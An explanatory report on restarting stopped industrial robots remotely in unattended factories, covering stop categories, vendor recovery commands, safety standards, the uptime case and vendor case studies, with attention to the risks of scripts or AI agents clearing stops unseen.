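# Restarting stopped robots with no one on site: uptime, human reset and AI agents

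## Why robots stop themselves and what a restart involves

Industrial robots move tools, parts or loads under program control. They include jointed arms that weld, pick and feed machine tools, and wheeled carriers that haul goods across a factory or warehouse. Most stop on their own when a sensor or the control system detects a possible danger to people or equipment. After many such stops, they stay still until someone clears the stop. On a staffed floor, an operator does this by walking over, looking at the robot and pressing a button.

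Suppose instead that an arm feeding a milling machine stops at 2 a.m. in a building that has been empty since 6 p.m. The milling machine finishes its part and sits idle. The arm's controller is on the network, so an engineer at home could send the command that clears the stop. So could a script or an AI agent. An AI agent is software, built on a language model or similar model, that chooses its own actions and carries them out through the commands available to it. Who or what may restart the robot?

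### Protective stops, emergency stops and safety faults

What a restart involves depends first on how the robot stopped. Engineers classify stops partly by what happens to the power, using categories from the electrical standard IEC 60204-1. In a category 0 stop, the machine cuts drive power at once and comes to rest uncontrolled. In category 1, it brakes to a controlled halt and then cuts power. In category 2, it halts and holds its position with the power on. The table combines accounts from two robot makers. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* covers arms designed to work near people, and MiR's *Types of stop* is a manual page for wheeled carriers.

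| | What triggers it | Drive power afterwards | What must happen before motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | The robot's own monitoring, or a safeguard such as a light curtain or laser scanner | Depends on the maker and the cause | The cause goes away; then the robot resumes by itself or someone resets it, depending on the setup |
| Emergency stop | A person presses a dedicated button | Off | Someone releases the button by hand, then resets the robot |
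| Safety fault | The safety system detects a violated limit or an error in itself | Off | Someone finds and fixes the fault, then resets the robot |

The emergency stop is the simplest case. On MiR's carriers, the button cuts power to every moving part, and the robot accepts no missions until someone releases the button and presses a second, flashing one. A network command cannot release the first button. An emergency stop at 2 a.m. in a supposedly empty building should also mean that somebody is inside, which is a reason to leave the robot stopped.

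Safety faults are a more likely cause of stops when no one is on site, because they can occur without a person triggering them. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* gives the example of a cut wire in the emergency stop circuit, which causes a category 0 stop. Restarting the robot before the wire is repaired would mean running it with an emergency stop that might not work.

Protective stops are less consistent across makers. When a light curtain or scanner stops one of Universal Robots' arms, the arm holds still under power, in category 2. ManualsLib's *1.1.3 Protective stop and emergency stop*, a copy of part of a manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, puts protective stops in category 0 or 1, so the motors lose power. Makers also differ on what separates a protective stop from a safety fault. MiR counts internal faults as protective stops. Universal Robots' FAQ describes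 excess force on the arm as triggering a protective stop, but elsewhere describes the power going off when any safety limit is exceeded. Anyone writing one recovery routine for a mixed fleet therefore cannot assume that "protective stop" means the same thing on every machine.

The 2025 edition of the robot safety standard, ISO 10218, adds a "normal stop" for ordinary pauses. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety firm, says this is partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. In its manual, MiR also advises against using the emergency stop for ordinary pauses, because a button that people press too often may eventually fail.

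### Reset and restart

A reset clears a stop so that the machine will accept a start command, but the reset alone must not cause motion. A restart is the separate command that sets the robot moving.

In a fenced cell, the arm stops when a technician opens the gate to go in and free a jammed part. The gate can then swing shut behind the technician, and its sensor gives the same signal it gave before anyone went in. If closing the gate were enough to restart the program, the arm would move with a person beside it. An interlock prevents this by blocking motion until someone resets the cell. Keeping the start command separate from the reset means that one mistaken click or stuck button does not move the arm.

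Both parts of the 2025 standard treat this as a separate safety function. ISO (2025), for robot makers, has a clause on the start/restart interlock and reset. ISO (2025), for complete robot cells, has a matching clause and another on safeguarding against unexpected restart. According to Universal Robots, the previous edition for robot makers, from 2011, did not explicitly require such an interlock. The new one requires a safety-rated version, meaning one that engineers have designed and verified to protect people with a stated reliability. The company aims to have its arms certified to the new edition by January 2027, and robots it sold under the old edition keep their original certification. Many of the arms now working at night therefore predate the rule, and in those cells the separation depends largely on how the installation was designed.

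Some robots, however, already restart without anyone's help. When the laser scanner on a MiR carrier detects an object in its protective zone, the carrier stops, then resumes two seconds after the object has gone. Universal Robots also allows a safeguard stop to end either automatically or by manual reset. Automatic resumption is reasonable for a carrier because the scanner covers the ground the carrier is about to cross, so an empty zone is good evidence that the person has left. A closed gate shows only that nobody is standing in the gateway, and someone may still be inside. The dispute over remote restart is mostly about stops like this, where the robot's sensors cannot establish whether the danger has passed.

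A reset can be a simple electrical signal. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* describes an input that clears a safeguard stop when its voltage goes from low to high. A push button next to the cell or a software-controlled relay can produce that change. The signal doesn't indicate who or what sent it, or whether anyone checked the cell first.

### What sets off a protective stop

Contact is the cause of stops that worries people most. Universal Robots' arms limit contact force without touch-sensitive skin. Their safety function calculates how much torque each joint can apply while keeping the force at the tool and elbow below a set limit, and the arm stops when it would otherwise exceed that limit. The ordinary controller then backs the arm off slightly, a movement the company explicitly excludes from the safety function.

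A robot may also stop because a person has entered a monitored area, which may be detected by a light curtain, a floor scanner or a door switch. Other stops come from the robot's own motion. Each joint has a permitted range, and virtual planes set in software mark the boundaries of the workspace. As the arm nears one of these limits, the controller slows it, or stops it before it crosses. Limits on speed, momentum, stopping time and stopping distance work in much the same way. Some stops don't involve a hazard. MiR's carriers, for example, enter a protective stop every time they start up and whenever someone turns the key between manual and automatic mode.

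A misplaced part can also stop a robot. If a bracket sits two centimetres out of position, the gripper comes down on it, the force rises to the limit, and the arm stops. The same limit would stop the arm if the gripper came down on somebody's forearm, because the calculation uses torque and no information about what the arm has hit.

Status messages do not always show why a robot stopped either. In ABB's documentation, a single "guard stop" state can follow a switch from automatic to manual mode, an emergency stop, an automatic stop, or the release of the enabling device (a grip switch that the operator must hold for the robot to move in manual mode). Another message means that the robot has possibly collided with something or has entered a restricted zone, and a remote engineer cannot tell from the message alone which of these happened.

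Better data helps explain why a robot stopped, but only up to a point. OPC Foundation's *7.9 ProtectiveStopFunctionType ObjectType Definition*, part of a vendor-neutral format for robot data, gives each protective stop function its own name and a flag that turns true when that function has initiated a stop. An engineer could then tell a door stop from a pendant stop, but not whether a worn latch or a cleaner walking into the cell caused the door stop. An older ABB manual, which survives as ManualsLib's *7.2 Emergency stops*, soundly advises operators to establish the reason for a stop and fix the fault before they switch the motors back on, but it was written for someone standing in front of the machine.

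### How common lights-out production is

Restarting a stopped robot is a pressing problem in lights-out production, which runs for a shift or longer with no one on the floor. Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, traces the ambition to the 1980s and treats current practice as a broad spectrum. Lights-out production works best where volume is high and variety is low. A cell that makes one part for weeks can run overnight unattended with pallet changers, robot loaders and automatic gauging, but a change of product or a single fixture drifting out of tolerance can disrupt it.

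Few plants are fully unattended, and the famous ones often have people in them. La Gaceta's *A oscuras y sin empleados*, an Argentine newspaper article and not a strong source on the engineering, lists the well-known examples: Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing, where staff supervise from a control room outside the production area; a FANUC plant in Japan that can reportedly run for 30 days without people; and Philips's shaver factory in the Netherlands, which has 128 robot arms and nine employees, whose job includes stepping in when an arm fails.

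The most recent examples are in China. For *探访“黑灯工厂”*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, 武 and 洪 (2026) visited Shenyang Machine Tool, which has converted three workshops to "dark factory" operation, and an ore-processing plant whose staff control the whole process from a centre two kilometres away. The report also puts the number of basic-level "smart factories" in China at more than 56,000, but that label is based on digital equipment and is little guide to whether a building is empty at night. No car plant is fully dark yet. Vezess' *Elveszik az autógyártók munkáját* (2026), a Hungarian article relaying Automotive News Europe, cites a forecast by Gartner and Warburg Research that the first will open by 2030 at the latest, and reports that 12 of the 25 largest carmakers are running advanced trials.

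Many ordinary machine shops, by contrast, report some unattended machining. AMT's *Advancing Means Getting Ahead* (2026), from the American machine-tool trade association, reports that 71% of the top-performing shops in a 2025 benchmarking survey did lights-out or unattended machining, as did 54% of the rest. In the questionnaire, Modern Machine Shop's *MMS TopShops Survey 2025* (2025), "lights-out or unattended machining" is one checkbox in a list of machining strategies, so the percentages can include both shops that leave one machine running after closing time and shops that run lights-out every night. The sample is also not random. The magazine's *2025 MMS Custom Report Sample* (2025) describes it as subscribers and visitors to related websites, and about nine in ten of the shops do contract or job work.

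This partly explains an apparent conflict with Singh, who thinks that job shops with short runs rarely recover the cost of unattended operation. These shops may rarely recover the cost of a fully automated plant but still find it worthwhile to let one cell run through the evening. For example, Aerotech Machining in Georgia, which recently bought a manual lathe, runs its smaller parts lights out, as Modern Machine Shop's *Where Manual Turning is as Valuable as CNC* mentions. Modern Machine Shop's *Inside the Top Shops Program* (2025) describes one Aerotech cell in which two operators look after three machines and 44 pallets.

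The survey also overstates how often a stopped robot is the problem. Only 54% of the top shops and 27% of the others use robots to load and unload parts, so at least 17% of the top shops and 27% of the others do some unattended machining without a robot loading the parts. Unattended machining doesn't seem to be spreading very fast, since 58% of surveyed job shops already reported it in AMT's *Job Shops by the Numbers* (2022).

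A second survey, EY's *Automation trends in component manufacturing*, had similar results. It asked 341 component makers in North America and Europe to place themselves on a six-level scale, with lights-out production at the top. Many chose level two or three, and EY suspects that some rated their best line rather than their average one. The typical site in 2026 is therefore staffed by day, with one or two cells left running after people leave. Unlike in a sealed dark factory, cleaners, security guards or employees who forgot something may still come in after hours.

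### Who is involved when a robot stops

The first part of ISO 10218 is for the vendor, which designs and sells the robot. The second part is for integrators and end users, as IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) explains. An integrator is the firm that builds a robot into a working installation, adding the gripper, the fencing and the connections to other machines. Universal Robots says that a bare arm counts as partly completed machinery and that the integrator is responsible for the risk assessment and the safety of the finished installation. A plant that does the integration itself takes on the same duty. This division of responsibility matters when a robot stops overnight, because the vendor may supply a command that clears the stop without knowing anything about the installation where someone will use it.

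Fleet operators run many robots, often across many sites, so they notice the cost of having staff walk to stopped robots sooner than anyone else. Amazon is the extreme case, with more than a million robots in over 300 facilities, according to AMT. If each robot needed a person to clear a stop just once a year, Amazon's staff would have to make more than 2,700 interventions a day.

The remote technician may work for any of these firms. When the arm stops, the technician gets a call and has to judge the situation from a stop state, a line in a log and perhaps a camera picture. The technician's remote options depend on which commands the vendor has made available over the network.

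## The remote recovery commands vendors provide

Remote recovery is easiest to follow on Universal Robots' e-Series arms, because the company's *Stop recovery* lists, in order, the commands to send after each kind of stop. Each command is a line of text sent over the network to the Dashboard Server, a program that runs on the arm's controller. An operator at the arm can do the same things on the teach pendant, the robot's handheld touchscreen.

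Someone first has to enable the Dashboard Server in the security settings and switch the robot to remote control mode. After that, sending a command takes very little code. A reply in the forum thread *Acknowledge Collisions Without Teach Pendant* gives a complete program for unlocking a stopped arm, which opens a connection, sends one line of text and prints the answer, without logging in.

### Which steps need a hand on the machine

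Universal Robots' recovery guide uses "protective stop" only for stops that the controller starts because the arm has come too close to one of its limits. When a light curtain or door switch stops the arm, the company calls it a safeguard stop. Safeguard stops have their own electrical reset input, and the Dashboard Server has no command for clearing them.

After a protective stop, the arm stands still with its power on, and three commands get it moving again without anyone touching the machine. "Close safety popup" dismisses the warning on the pendant. "Unlock protective stop" resets the safety system to normal. "Play" restarts the program from where it stopped.

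The program continues from the same point, so the arm first finishes the movement that the stop interrupted. If a gripper stopped on a misplaced bracket and nobody has moved the bracket, the gripper will press down on it again and the arm will probably stop again. A script that unlocks every stop will make the arm keep pressing until something bends or breaks.

After an emergency stop, someone has to release the button by hand. The remaining steps can be done remotely: closing the popup, sending "brake release" to free the joints, and sending "play". The program then starts again from the beginning. The steps are the same for what Universal Robots calls a system emergency stop.

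The person who released the button may still be standing next to the arm when the remote commands arrive. On MiR's carriers, someone also has to press a second button on the machine, so the person there decides when it can run again. With Universal Robots' sequence, whoever sends the commands decides, unless the integrator adds a local reset.

After a safety fault, the robot has cut its own power, so recovery takes more commands:

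1. "Close safety popup" dismisses the message.
2. "Restart safety" reboots the safety system and leaves the arm powered off. Despite its name, the command does not start motion and belongs to the reset.
3. "Power on" starts up the arm, with the brakes still engaged.
4. "Brake release" frees the joints.
5. "Play" runs the program from the beginning.

All five steps can run over the network. Oddly, a person has to be present to undo a button press but not to restart an arm after a safety fault. Rebooting the safety system presumably repeats its internal checks, so a lasting fault such as a cut wire should show up again, but an intermittent one might not.

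For some faults, the right response is to leave the robot off. Universal Robots has warned owners of UR20 and UR30 arms running certain software versions that a joint could fail catastrophically. Once the software is upgraded, one safety message means the robot has detected a potential failure, and the company tells owners not to restart or use it. The general recovery sequence makes no exception for that message. Someone who hadn't read the warning could therefore write a script that sends the five commands after every fault, including this one.

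Plants that use PROFIsafe, a protocol for carrying safety signals over an industrial network, have an extra step. After "restart safety", the robot enters a PROFIsafe emergency stop and will not power on until it receives an "acknowledge safety" signal. That signal can come from a button or from a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that coordinates the machines in a cell. The step therefore guarantees a human reset only if the integrator has connected the signal to a control that a person must operate and has placed it where that person can see the arm.

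Restarting a program from the beginning discards the interrupted movement, but it can still cause a collision. The arm may have stopped inside a milling machine with a part in its gripper. If the program's first move is written for an arm that is clear of the machine, a restart could drive it into the door frame. Before restarting or continuing the program, the sender needs to know where the arm is and what it is holding.

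### What the built-in limits prevent

Remote control mode separates network control from control at the pendant. If a sender tries a restricted command outside this mode, the robot returns an error with an instruction to switch to remote control, according to Universal Robots' *Dashboard Server e-Series, port 29999*. This protects a technician working within reach of the arm with the pendant in hand, but not a cleaner who walks into the cell and never touches the pendant. To be able to recover a cell overnight, staff also have to leave it in remote control mode when they go home, so the mode doesn't show that the cell is empty.

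The separation has also failed in practice. Universal Robots' *SAFETY NOTICE* (2026) warned customers that in software versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0, some services kept accepting remote commands while a person was controlling the robot from the pendant. The settings screen could also show services as disabled when they were running. An accident could have happened only if someone had manually opened network ports, an operator was within reach of the arm, and an outside party connected and moved it. The company found the problem in its own testing, had no reports of it from customers and rated the probability as low. It told owners to update to version 5.25.1 or higher. Integrators should still not rely on remote control mode alone to protect people from network commands.

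A second limit is a five-second wait before unlocking. Universal Robots' *Dashboard Server Remote Control Interface e-Series* contradicts itself about when the wait applies. According to its introduction, only robots that have had too many protective stops must wait, and all other stops can be unlocked immediately, but the entry for the command itself applies the wait to every protective stop, so integrators will have to test their own software version.

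Under either reading, the wait prevents a script from unlocking an arm immediately after it stops. But five seconds is too short for a remote technician to open a camera feed and look around the cell, and a script can just wait and retry. The error message for an early attempt includes the advice "Always inspect cause of protective stop before unlocking", but the robot cannot detect whether anyone has done so.

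The third limit is on repeated protective stops, which the controller counts separately for each joint and each type of stop. When one count reaches 50 within eight hours, the robot reports error 163, for too frequent protective stops. The only documented consequence is the same five-second wait, after which the sender can unlock the arm as before. Universal Robots says the error is meant to make the user aware of the problem.

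The warning helps anyone who reads it find the cause of frequent stops. Universal Robots' *CODE 163* attributes them to an error in the application or a hardware failure in the joint. It tells users to check for collisions and for wrong payload, centre of gravity or acceleration settings; if those are all in order, the joint needs repair. But the threshold is so high that an arm stopping every ten minutes on the same joint for the same reason will stop 48 times in eight hours without triggering the error. Because the warning depends on a count of stops, it also cannot help in the most serious case, when the first stop of the night is caused by contact with a person.

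A less prominent but stronger restriction applies to the commands for loading a program or an installation file (which holds the robot's setup, including its safety settings). These commands fail if the installation requires someone to confirm the safety configuration. A remote sender can therefore choose which program the arm runs, but cannot use these commands to bypass that confirmation.

Universal Robots' "set operational mode" command switches the robot between manual and automatic mode. The company does not restrict it to remote control and relies instead on the sender's location. It intends the command for devices such as key card readers and tells integrators to put the device near the robot. But the command is a line of text like the others, and nothing in it shows that the sender is nearby.

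### Who asked for the commands, and why

The Dashboard Server is older than the e-Series. Universal Robots' *Dashboard Server CB-Series, port 29999* covers an earlier generation of controllers, starting with software version 1.4. Version 3.1 added the commands for closing a safety popup and unlocking a protective stop. They appear in the oldest entry of the company's *Release note Software version 3.1.x.x*, which dates from March 2015 at the latest. The company gave no reason for adding them.

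The same release notes describe a fault that made a reset act as a restart. Resetting a safeguard stop also resumed a paused program, until Universal Robots fixed the fault in one 3.1 update. Another update made the controller back the arm off by about 10 mm after a protective stop, to avoid clamping whatever it had hit.

Users' forum posts are better evidence of why people wanted the commands. A machine builder who posts as Jannis describes selling machines with built-in UR5 and UR10 arms and no teach pendant. When an arm enters a protective stop, the machine's PLC sends "unlock protective stop" and then "play". Neither "unlock protective stop" nor "close safety popup" would clear a safety violation, so the company had to shut down the controller and start it again, which took more than two minutes. With a pendant, the same recovery took a few seconds. Jannis asked for a better way, and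 another user replied that the communication interfaces could not reset a violation.

The request came up because there was no pendant, and the machine still had an operator. Jannis explains that the PLC does not unlock stops until the customer has reset the error messages on the machine's own control panel. In this setup, the network command connects one control panel to another, and a person can still look at the arm before pressing anything. The same command also works when the panel is in another city or a script replaces the operator.

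Other users wanted to remove the person from recovery. In *Handling errors and exceptions without using Pendant*, someone asks how to recover from a protective stop automatically. The reply recommends the Dashboard Server but warns that automatic recovery may be a safety risk if the stop was "valid". The user answers that it works. Universal Robots' *Protective Stop Service Note* (2020) prohibits automatic reset, although the company's commands make it easy.

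The missing command arrived for the e-Series in September 2018. Universal Robots' *Release note Software version 5.1.x.x* (2018) introduces "restart safety" for faults and violations, and advises users to check the error log and make sure that restarting is acceptable first. Requests like Jannis's may have led to the command, but the UR5 and UR10 are older models, and Universal Robots' *Release note Software version 3.7.x.x* (2018), released for those models on the same day, does not list it. The forum copy also has no dates. It is reasonable to infer that the company was responding to customers' demand for faster recovery, though it did not say so.

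Later updates made unattended recovery more practical, though they weren't explicitly about it. Universal Robots added output signals that turn on when a protective stop, fault or violation ends a program, so other equipment can detect the stop without polling the robot. It also added settings for switching off remote access to the Dashboard Server and restricting which parts of a network can reach the robot. Universal Robots' *Release note Software version 3.14.x.x* (2020) describes a bug in applications that used the server "to control safety functions", so the company clearly knew by then how some customers were using it.

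PolyScope X, the company's newer robot software, initially had no equivalent. In *Remote Control Mode in Polyscope X*, a user trying to connect a MiR carrier to an arm asks where the remote mode has gone. Universal Robots restored it in August 2025 with stricter conditions, set out in its *Release note Software version 10.10.x* (2025). Remote Mode works only while the robot is in automatic mode, and it locks the pendant's screen so nobody can edit or control anything there. If a wired mode switch puts the robot into manual, control returns to the pendant.

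The recovery commands followed in October 2025, in version 10.11. A new interface called the Robot API replaced the Dashboard Server and takes commands as ordinary web requests. It can unlock a protective stop, restart the safety system, power the arm on and off, release the brakes, and load and play programs. It returns an error if the robot is not in a state that fits the request, for example if someone asks to unlock an arm that is not in a protective stop. The command to restart the safety system leaves error messages open on the pendant, which Universal Robots says is for safety reasons.

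In *Release note Software version 10.11.x* (2025), Universal Robots says the new design makes it easier to connect the robot to external automation systems and "cloud-based orchestration tools". The company gives this as a reason for the interface as a whole and does not claim there that the commands are meant for restarting arms in empty buildings, but a cloud tool is unlikely to be running next to the robot.

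Version 10.12 later added program uploads to the interface, according to ROS's *PolyScope version compatibility*, a guide for programmers who control these arms with outside software. A remote sender can now give the arm new movements as well as restart old ones. Universal Robots' *SW 10.14.0 Release Notes* (2026) describes background programs that keep reacting to sensors while the robot is stopped. An integrator could use one to record whether a door opened during the stop, information the unlock command doesn't require.

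### How other vendors' commands compare

Equipment could clear a robot's stop through wired signals long before these interfaces existed. ManualsLib's *Clear Robot Failure (Input)*, a page from a manual for Denso's RC5 controller, describes a terminal that other equipment can use to clear an error. The equipment turns on the "clear robot failure" signal, then waits at least one millisecond before turning on a second signal that prepares the robot for operation. The error then disappears from the pendant.

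Denso's controller ignores the motor power signal while the clear signal is on. The equipment has to wait for the failure output to turn off, release the clear signal, and then switch on the motors. A single stuck relay therefore cannot both clear the error and power up the arm. This order protects against a wiring or timing fault but not against a carelessly written program, because a PLC can still send the signals in sequence with no one present.

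Boston Dynamics' *Reset Safety Stop Command with the Python SDK* provides short scripts that reset either of the two safety stops, primary or redundant, on Spot, the company's four-legged robot. The sender must hold the "body lease", which gives it control of the robot's body, and the robot must have the relevant safety hardware. The lease determines who may command the robot, which Universal Robots' remote control mode does only coarsely. The possible replies cover success, unsuitable hardware, an unknown stop type and a failed command, but not why the robot stopped or who is near it.

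MiR's carriers, by contrast, resume by themselves after a scanner stop and need no recovery command, so fleet operators avoid many remote interventions. This automatic restart is the only mechanism in the table that depends on whether the cause of the stop has gone.

| Command or mechanism | What it clears | What gates it | Does it check the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Robots: "unlock protective stop" | A protective stop | Remote control mode; a five-second wait, at least after repeated stops | No; the company advises inspecting it |
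| Universal Robots: "restart safety" | A safety fault; the arm stays powered off | Remote control mode; a further acknowledgement with PROFIsafe | No; the company advises reading the error log |
| Universal Robots: Robot API | The same two | Remote Mode; the robot must be in a matching state | No, only the robot's state |
| ManualsLib (Denso): "clear robot failure" | An error that stopped the robot | Two wired signals in a fixed order | No check described |
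| Boston Dynamics: safety stop reset | Spot's primary or redundant safety stop | The body lease and suitable hardware | No check described |
| MiR: automatic resumption | A stop for an object in the scanner's zone | Two seconds with the zone clear | Yes, within the scanner's view |

### Software that sends the commands automatically

Most integrators don't need to write their own recovery script for a Universal Robots arm. The recovery commands are included in the arm's driver for ROS (Robot Operating System), a widely used open-source framework for robot software. ROS's *Dashboard client* makes each command available to other programs, with a note that the user is responsible for making sure the cause of a protective stop is resolved before unlocking the arm. Programmers have started to give language models similar access, as Zhuang does in *dashboard.py*.

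The driver also includes a higher-level helper that starts by default. ROS's *Robot state helper* explains that another program can request an end state: powered off, powered on with the brakes engaged, or running. The helper then powers up the arm, releases the brakes and, if the caller wants, starts the program. ROS says this can automate some of the manual work of starting a robot and recovering from errors, but does not list which stops the helper clears. An integrator should check this in the source code before using the helper, because a request for "running" could include an unlock that nobody deliberately chose.

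The ROS and Universal Robots documentation also differs on what the program does after a stop. The ROS documentation warns that protective stops and emergency stops only pause the program, so a resumed arm carries on with what it was doing. In Universal Robots' own sequence, the program continues after a protective stop but starts from the beginning after an emergency stop. The difference may come from the software version or from how the program was started.

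ROS recommends stopping the program and restarting it from the beginning after any fault, and the helper has an option for this. When used with another part of the driver, the option also cancels movements that an outside computer had already ordered. It removes the risk that the arm will finish an interrupted movement into whatever stopped it, but the caller must still check whether the path to the program's first position is clear.

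## The case for restarting robots with no one on site

Corey Greenwald runs a lights-out machine shop in Romeo, Michigan. One Sunday afternoon, he was at the beach when he learned from his phone that a machine had stopped. According to Michigan Public's radio report *Lights-Out Machining* (2011), he could look at the machine through a camera, log in to find the fault, recalculate the program and reload it from there. He could not press start, so someone had to go in.

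Greenwald's machines cut metal and are not robot arms, but a network restart command would remove this last step. People who want remote recovery argue that many stops take minutes to fix and that waiting for a person costs far more than the fix.

### How much of a night one stop can cost

Production Machining's *Remote Alerts Keep Productivity in Motion* describes the old routine for unattended work as loading the machine, setting the program, going home and praying. A single broken tool, jammed bar or power spike could stop production for a whole weekend. The article promotes alarm software, but a shop described in Today's Machining World (2008) worked in much the same way. Its 26 machines ran alone after the second shift left, and if one shut down, the staff checked the event log the next morning to see what had happened.

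Shops take this risk because they have people on site for so little of the week. Modern Machine Shop's *Running unattended at night lets machine shop serve new customers during day* profiles an owner who staffs his shop for one shift, five days a week, but wants useful output in all 168 hours. If that shift lasts eight hours, no one is on site for 128 hours a week.

How much a shop loses depends on how often its machines stop. Take a robot cell that runs unattended for T hours, and suppose that the first stop ends production until morning. If stops come at random, at an average rate of λ per running hour, the chance that the cell is still running after t hours is e^(−λt). Adding up that chance over the whole shift gives the expected running time:

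(1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

For a 12-hour shift and one stop per 24 running hours, the cell runs for about 9.4 hours on average. Around 61% of nights pass without a stop, and on the others the cell stays idle from the first stop until the shift ends. With one stop every 4 running hours, the cell runs for only about 3.8 hours on average and finishes the night without a stop one time in twenty.

Now suppose someone clears each stop remotely in 10 minutes. The cell runs for 1/λ hours on average and then stands still for a sixth of an hour, so it runs for a fraction (1/λ) / (1/λ + 1/6) of the night. That gives about 11.9 hours for the cell that rarely stops and 11.5 for the one that often does. The table adds a case in which an on-call employee drives in and restarts the cell two hours after each stop. All the figures are illustrative and do not come from a real plant.

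| Average running time between stops | First stop ends the shift | Employee drives in, 2 hours per stop | Remote recovery, 10 minutes per stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 9.4 hours | 11.1 hours | 11.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 3.8 hours | about 8 hours | 11.5 hours |

Remote recovery gains 7.7 hours a night for the cell that stops every 4 hours and 2.5 hours for the more reliable cell. For the more reliable cell, an employee on call already saves most of the lost time and has to drive in only every second night or so. The less reliable cell would need about two trips a night, which few people would agree to for long. The uptime case is therefore strongest for cells that stop several times a night, although frequent stops can also be a sign of bad design.

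A remote technician can't replace a broken tool or pull out a jammed bar, so the calculation is too optimistic in assuming that someone can clear every stop remotely. If one stop in four needs someone on site, the cell that stops every 4 hours runs for about 8.3 hours instead of 11.5, because the first such stop ends production for the night. That is still more than twice the 3.8 hours it would run with no recovery.

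Someone also has to answer the alerts. With 10-minute recoveries, the less reliable cell stops about three times a night, and whoever is on call has to wake up each time. Matt Jamison, who helps run a small job shop in Michigan, warned in Cutting Tool Engineering that owners who use remote monitoring without first making their machines run longer unattended are "going to be up all night". A large operator can spread this work over a paid night team, but a firm with one or two cells can't, so it is tempting to have a script or an AI agent answer the alerts.

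### Distance and staffing

Cox (2023), in *Industrial Robots*, describes a situation he expects integrators to recognise. A robot stops during production, and the integrator can't get there until the next morning. Changing one waypoint, a stored position on the arm's path, fixes the problem and takes less than 10 minutes. The scenario is Cox's own illustration, and he is vice president of engineering at Olis Robotics, a Seattle company that sells remote recovery for robot arms.

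The integrators he quotes are early customers, so they are not neutral either, but their accounts are more specific. Blake Krieger of Infinity Robotics in Minnesota says the system saved his firm three site visits within a few weeks of installation. Karl Ericsson of SE Automation in Stockholm used to support customers by phone, WhatsApp and video call, and can now see the cell and the robot's pendant.

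CRG Automation, a packaging integrator in Kentucky, used to send engineers by plane. In Ryden's *A Fresh Approach to Robot Monitoring and Management*, the company's director of engineering, Dillon Sego, gives a reason for using recordings that is separate from travel time. An engineer who arrives hours after a stop often can't tell how it happened without seeing it happen again, whereas a recording shows the original stop. A remote technician with good video may therefore know more about the cause than someone standing in front of the stopped arm, though less about what is in the cell now.

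Sego also says that smaller companies hesitate to buy robots because they have few engineers to look after them. Night cover is hard for such firms because keeping one person on site around the clock takes more than four full-time employees at 40 hours a week, even if the robot needs that person for only 10 minutes a night.

Many firms can't fill their day-shift jobs. EMIT Technologies in Sheridan, Wyoming, has 55 welders and probably needs 70, its chief executive told Cowboy State Daily (*Sheridan Manufacturers Are Adding Robots And Hiring Workers At The Same Time*, 2026). The company is adding four robotic arms for repetitive parts, which it expects to free about 22 welders for harder work. A worker still starts each job with a button and, in one employee's word, has to "babysit" the robot. An arm like that saves labour during the day, but it can't run a night shift unless somebody stays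 with it.

Removing the operator can also reveal stops that nobody knew about. Modern Machine Shop describes a shop that had cut its staff from 70 to 29 and was wary of hiring again when orders came back in 2009. Its first try at unattended machining went well, but when the owner extended it to other machines, the shop ran into what the magazine calls "previously invisible problems". Operators had presumably been fixing small problems as they worked. If so, a shop that estimates its night-time stops from its daytime records will expect too few.

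### What happened at Precision Cobotics' customer

Olis Robotics puts several cameras and a small computer beside a robot cell. When the robot stops, the system sends an alert, and the user opens a browser to see live video, the error log and a replay of the moments before the stop. The user can then move the arm in small steps, for example to make the gripper release a part, and restart the program.

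Automation World's *Kawasaki Robotics and Olis Robotics Partner on Remote Monitoring and Control* (2024) describes how Olis chief executive Fredrik Ryden used a Kawasaki arm that puts corner boards on pallets to explain a remote restart at a trade fair. The log showed that the robot had not found a corner board. An expert would watch the replay, decide that the system only needed restarting, select the main program and press play. In the same article, Alex Boffi of Kawasaki claims that no major robot platform has remote error recovery built in, but Universal Robots arms had by then accepted network commands for unlocking and restarting for about nine years. Olis mainly adds video, which lets the expert find out why the arm stopped before sending those commands.

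*Remote Robot Monitoring & Control Slashes Downtime Costs* (Ryden, 2024) gives the most detailed case, though Ryden has an obvious interest in presenting it favorably. A customer of the Pennsylvania integrator Precision Cobotics used a UR20, a large arm from Universal Robots, to pick parts out of two wire bins at least three feet deep. The arm loaded each part into a machine tool and put the finished part on a conveyor. When Precision Cobotics was alerted that the arm had gone into a protective stop, people at the plant were guessing at the cause. The integrator's staff saw on video that a bin was badly dented, which the system had not been set up to handle. They then recovered and restarted the robot remotely.

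The case is good evidence that video can show why a robot stopped when its status messages would not. It is weaker evidence for restarting robots in empty buildings, because people at the plant could have looked into the cell and pressed a button. Ryden also doesn't give the recovery time, saying only that it was "a fraction" of what a site visit would have taken.

He also does not say what happened to the bin. A restart does not remove a dent, so either someone at the plant changed the bin or the integrator changed the program, and only the program could have been changed with no one on site. The running-time calculation treats stops as independent, but stops like this one recur until someone removes the cause. When they do, remote recovery saves much less time than 10-minute restarts would suggest.

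In another of Ryden's cases, an engineer at Pearson Packaging Systems saw from the images that a robot designed for a right-handed position was working in a left-handed one, and says his team solved the problem in 30 seconds. CRG's example is limited to commissioning, when engineers are still finding and removing the faults in a new cell. Sego told Automation World that his firm no longer needs someone on site around the clock during that period. Stops are frequent then, so the gain is large, and engineers who know the cell well are already watching it.

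### Noticing the stop

Some of the time that remote recovery saves comes from noticing the stoppage sooner. Automation World's *Closing The Alerting Gap On Automated Lines* describes AtlasIED, a manufacturer in Texas, where a machine in an out-of-the-way part of the plant could stand still for up to 30 minutes before anyone noticed. In injection moulding, a 20-minute stoppage could lead to 60 to 90 minutes of lost production because the machine then needed a full reset.

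AtlasIED connected 10 automated lines to notification software. An alert repeats every minute, goes to a supervisor after 30 minutes and to the plant manager after an hour. The company reported less downtime and fewer full resets afterwards, but the source is an article that argues for this kind of software and gives no figures for the improvement.

The moulding example supports the case for fast recovery, since the cost of a stop jumps once the machine has stood for too long. A remote restart after 10 minutes might avoid that jump, while an employee with a two-hour drive would arrive too late. But AtlasIED got its improvement from alerts alone, with its own staff walking to the machines. If a plant installs alerts and remote restart together and its downtime falls, it cannot attribute the whole reduction to remote restart. On a staffed shift, the alerts may account for most of it.

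### The claim of "up to 90%"

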